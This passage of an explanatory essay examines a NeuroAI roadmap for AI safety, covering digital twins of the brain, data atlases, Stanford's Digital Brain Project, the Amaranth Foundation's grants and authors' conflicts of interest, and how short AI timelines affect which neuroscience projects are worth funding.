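In *Building AI Neuroscience*, which Amaranth published on 4 June 2026, Mineault gave another answer to the complaint about speed by discussing how AI agents could accelerate neuroscience itself. These agents are language models equipped to read papers, propose hypotheses, write analysis code and design experiments. He cites one that achieved state-of-the-art results in predicting neural activity. He thought such agents still had limited autonomy in June, but he expected that to change, as it had with coding agents. He expected the lasting bottleneck to be specialised neuroscience skills, which require more data and software engineering than one laboratory can provide.

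An agent can test code in seconds, whereas an experiment on an animal or a person is slow and expensive. Mineault therefore wants to move as much of the work as possible "from the world of atoms to the world of bits". Agents would study existing datasets and digital twins, and researchers would then test the resulting hypotheses on real brains, a process he calls closing the loop.

The datasets would have to be what Mineault calls atlases, complete and varied enough for researchers to answer questions the makers did not foresee. His examples are the Natural Scenes Dataset of brain scans, the Allen Brain Cell Atlas of gene activity, and FlyWire, the connectome of a fruit fly. They follow the FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In practice, this means careful labels, open platforms, sample code and a way for programs to fetch the data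 directly. Mineault also wants the teams who will model the data to help plan its collection.

In the essay, Mineault promises advice on what funders should prioritise. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, a newsletter article on paying for neurotechnology, describes an essay, probably this one, as a roundup of bets on data generation, including atlases and digital twins, that would make clinical research less risky. This suggests that the essay has a wider purpose than the roadmap. The benefits Mineault mentions at the start are treatments for neurodegenerative disease and a better understanding of intelligence, not AI safety.

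Other neuroscientists have asked for similar infrastructure. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain’s complexity* calls for global data archives and large-scale computing, and says someone has to pay to store and curate the data. Mineault adds AI agents to the argument. If agents can do much of the analysis, a good atlas becomes more valuable, but collecting the data for it still takes animals, volunteers and time.

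### Whether prediction explains anything

Another objection to digital twins is that a model can also predict the brain without helping anyone understand it. In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate on this between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist who had reviewed an early version of the roadmap. They also discussed whether an explanation of the brain must include the body, as the roadmap's embodied twins do. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink released or began building one that year.

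Sceptics often compare these models with older theories. In the 1950s, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a nerve impulse with equations in four variables. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that the equations predicted the shape of the impulse and showed that it is caused by sodium flowing quickly into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely accurate but gives people no comparable theory to reason with. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the same worry about models that may have too many parameters for anyone to reduce them to a few principles.

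The best reply is that scientists can look for explanations in a predictive model, though they still have to extract them. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) compares a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, on which scientists could run experiments, to a flight simulator. Researchers have already used such twins to study how the preferred stimuli of neurons in the visual cortex change with the animal's state, and how these neurons combine a detail with its surroundings.

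How much this matters for safety depends on how the twin is used. Accurate predictions are enough if engineers only want noise-free training data, but finding new algorithms for robustness requires an explanation. The search for the brain's loss functions also requires one, where good predictions have already failed to distinguish between the candidates.

### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

A large test of the data-first approach began in November 2026, when Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced that it would build a digital twin of the human brain from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people, collected over five years. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai is also contributing. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford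 declined to disclose the budget, and doubts remain about whether the project is useful or feasible.

Stanford's plan calls for about 140 hours per person. Meta's TRIBE v2, introduced in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), used a little over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, or less than an hour and a half each on average. It predicted responses to new stimuli, tasks and people several times more accurately than traditional models, so useful prediction doesn't require as many hours per person as Stanford plans. The extra hours might matter more for capturing how one person's brain behaves across many situations.

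The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They do these tasks in a powerful MRI scanner, which locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and separately while wearing magnetic sensors, which track it by the millisecond. The team plans to measure how its model's accuracy grows with data, compare the model with simpler ones, and test it on other groups' datasets and under conditions left out of training. It also plans to release the data and models to researchers worldwide.

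The case for collecting more data of this kind will be stronger if accuracy keeps rising with more hours of scanning, but if it soon levels off, the limit may lie in what scanners can measure. Stanford's team hopes to get past this limit with a model required to match the detailed scans, the fast magnetic signals and the volunteers' behaviour together. They propose that such a model will reveal finer activity than any of these sources shows directly, rivalling what implanted electrodes could record. Mineault and colleagues had been doubtful about learning so much from scans, because many different models can fit the same averages. A direct way to settle the question would be to compare the model's predictions with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

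## Shorter timelines and the Amaranth Foundation's funding

The Amaranth Foundation was already funding several projects of the kind the roadmap recommends when it published the roadmap. Its grants show which ideas the people closest to the roadmap were willing to fund, although they also reflect the interests of one donor, James Fickel.

In 2016, when he was 25, Fickel put the $400,000 he had earned from software and share trading into Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then priced at about 80 cents a token. *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum* (Vance, 2024) reports that this investment alone made him a billionaire. Fickel tired of cryptocurrency during the pandemic, began reading about the science of ageing, and founded Amaranth in 2021. Within 18 months it had invested $100 million, about 70% of it in start-ups. One was developing drugs to lengthen the lives of dogs,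 and another was trying to clear plaque from arteries. Amaranth later moved into brain science by way of Alzheimer's disease and mental health.

Fickel told Vance that he thinks nobody really knows which increases in an AI system's abilities are safe. He would therefore give AI systems values and ways of representing the world that resemble ours, and hold them near human abilities until people learn to design more powerful minds safely. He said a digital model of the brain could help train these systems. Holding AI near human abilities goes further than the roadmap's preference for methods that don't raise capability drastically.

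In its post *The Foundations of Tomorrow*, Amaranth reports nearly $100 million in grants and over $250 million in investments made with Starbloom Capital, its sister investment firm. These totals cover all its fields, including longevity, so they don't show how much it has spent on AI safety. (An undated Amaranth page, *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, gives a lower figure of "over $50M" donated and committed to research.) According to the post, Amaranth now concentrates on NeuroAI and AI safety and is particularly interested in prosocial behaviour and the architecture of biological networks.

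### Grants that came before the roadmap

The largest relevant grant with a published sum is $30 million for the Enigma Project at Stanford. Vance described it in November 2024 as the foundation's most recent contribution, so Amaranth chose the project before the roadmap could have influenced the decision. Enigma's researchers simultaneously record an animal's neural activity, what it sees and how it behaves, then train networks of about a billion parameters on the combined data. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes the goal as a single foundation model of the brain that would be useful well beyond one experiment.

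Enigma is closest to the roadmap's sensory digital twins, although its behavioural data also makes it similar to the embodied ones. Mineault calls it the largest functional atlas ever collected, meaning a map of what neurons do rather than how they connect. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* quotes him crediting a new generation of Neuropixels probes with raising the project's throughput fourfold. At the roadmap's estimated rate of progress for electrodes, a fourfold increase in the number of neurons recorded at once would take more than ten years. Throughput is a slightly different measure, but the example supports Mineault's view that funders should weigh building new tools against collecting more data with existing ones.

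It is less clear that Enigma can do what Fickel hopes. Recordings of animals responding to pictures could help engineers copy the way brains represent the visible world, but these recordings are a poor source of information about human values, which, according to Byrnes, begin in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Amaranth's interest in prosocial behaviour is closer to Byrnes's priority and to the roadmap's chapter on the brain's loss functions, but Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech work mainly on other questions.

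By November 2024, Amaranth had also funded E11 Bio, which fits the proposal for biophysically detailed models. Todd Huffman and Andrew Payne founded E11 in 2021 as one of the first focused research organisations. Its staff physically enlarge samples of mouse brain so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail, and label neurons with combinations of proteins that serve as barcodes. E11 began releasing datasets and open-source tools in 2025.

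Moritz Helmstaedter, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, has proposed a competing plan to E11's that would map a whole human brain within a decade for $10 billion to $20 billion. Technicians would cut a donated brain into about 50,000 blocks, stain and slice each one, and run thousands of electron microscopes in parallel for five to ten years. They would delete the images soon after analysis and keep only the map of connections, which would take up a few dozen petabytes. If barcodes bring the cost below $1 billion, as hoped in the roadmap, E11's approach could cost less than a tenth as much as Helmstaedter's.

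Forest Neurotech makes ultrasound implants for imaging the brain and studying mental illness and neurological disease. It doesn't exactly match any of the eight proposals, but the roadmap recommends ultrasound as part of its project on better neural interfaces. Interfaces that carry more data would help most with finetuning AI on brain data, where slow data transfer is a major obstacle. Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest in 2023, and it reached human testing in less than three years, unusually fast for an implant.

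Norman and Aflalo then helped found Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that took its initial technical direction from Forest. OpenAI joined Merge's first funding round in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that put the round at $252 million, more than eight times Amaranth's grant to Enigma. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity.

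Merge shows that a philanthropic project can attract far more private money once the technology looks promising, and that its purpose can change along the way. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI presents the interfaces as a natural way for people to use AI and plans to help Merge with scientific foundation models, but it doesn't argue that the interfaces will make AI systems safer. A donor concerned with safety may therefore do more good by funding work that has no obvious customers, such as testing whether brain data improves robustness.

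### Authors who fund or receive the money

Several of the roadmap's authors have a stake in these projects. Joanne Peng, one of the three lead authors, is Amaranth's research director and led its investments in Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest. The Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D* lists Tolias, another co-author, as a co-founding director of Enigma.

Andrew Payne co-founded E11 Bio. Adam Marblestone sits on Amaranth's advisory board and runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 and helped to start Forest.

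These ties don't make the roadmap's judgements wrong. Its authors reported that adversarial training worked better than brain data in their own simulations, which was awkward for Amaranth because it had just put $30 million into recording visual neurons. Outside reviewers also commented on drafts, including Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. But their comments weren't endorsements, and the roadmap's large projects closely resemble work that Amaranth already supported. Its recommendations are therefore weak evidence that an independent panel would have chosen the same projects.

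### The 2025 request for ideas

Mineault grew more concerned about AI soon after the roadmap came out. In spring 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that he was drafting a newsletter post on why he was "more worried now than 6 months ago". By mid-May he had published a post on whether safety had caught up with capabilities.

That summer, Amaranth issued a request for information called *Neuroscience and the Path to Safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence), asking for ideas of up to two pages by 29 August 2025. In his announcement, Mineault asked how brain science could "guide & govern frontier-scale AGI", and specifically invited ideas for scenarios between 2025 and 2028. In the request, Amaranth assumed that largely autonomous AI research systems would arrive by late 2027, and cited a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Amaranth doesn't appear to have published the responses,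 so it is hard to tell whether they changed its grants.

The assumption is hard to reconcile with the roadmap's seven-year projects, which would end in late 2031 if they had all started when the roadmap appeared. The table compares this assumption with the likely timing of other work. The dates for E11 and Forest are estimates based on the usual five to seven years for a focused research organisation.

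| Milestone | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| E11 Bio completes a typical term | 2026 to 2028 |
| Largely autonomous AI research, as Amaranth's request assumed | Late 2027 |
| Forest Neurotech completes a typical term | 2028 to 2030 |
| Electrodes record twice as many neurons as in late 2024, on the roadmap's trend | Early 2030 |
| The roadmap's large projects finish | Late 2031 |
| Stanford's Digital Brain Project finishes collecting data | Late 2031 |
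| Helmstaedter's human connectome, if funders back it soon | Mid-2030s |

Recent measurements make the 2027 assumption look more plausible than it did when Amaranth adopted it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025, had reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would manage tasks of more than 300 hours, about two months of full-time work, by the end of 2027.

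METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model's completing a long one half the time doesn't show that it can run a research programme. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Forecasts remain uncertain, and the AI Futures Project noted in the subtitle of its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had promised to revise its estimates "in both directions".

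### What could still arrive in time

The work most likely to produce results by late 2027 needs no new hardware. By the roadmap's estimate, a good model of the primary visual cortex needs only a few hours of data, so a laboratory that already records from macaques could test how visual neurons respond to adversarial images. Researchers could also finetune existing models on human judgements, or build benchmarks that compare how people and AI systems represent the world. Interpretability research also progresses quickly, but neuroscience may have little left to add to it.

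The roadmap leaves most of this work to ordinary academic research, but a funder who accepted the 2027 assumption would have reason to pay for these small studies first. Even a negative result could keep the funder from spending years collecting recordings for a method that doesn't work.

Longer projects can still be worth funding if they might finish before dangerous systems arrive. If a funder sees a 30% chance that a seven-year project will finish in time, the project would need to offer more than three times the safety benefit of an equally expensive study that was certain to do so. A human connectome might meet that standard if it led to a safe design for general AI, but nobody has shown that it would.

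Neuroscience could also speed up. In spring 2025 Mineault pointed out that new indicators, the molecules that make active neurons visible under a microscope, were becoming far easier to design, and that forecasts for the field had not accounted for this. If AI agents take over much of the analysis, as his June 2026 essay proposes, the recordings that Enigma makes now could become more valuable.

This is the best argument for collecting data even on short timelines, but it only works if the data is ready first. Agents might find a promising principle in Enigma's recordings within days. Researchers would still have to check it in living animals and show that it made an AI system safer. Meanwhile, developers using similar agents might already be training the next generation of models.
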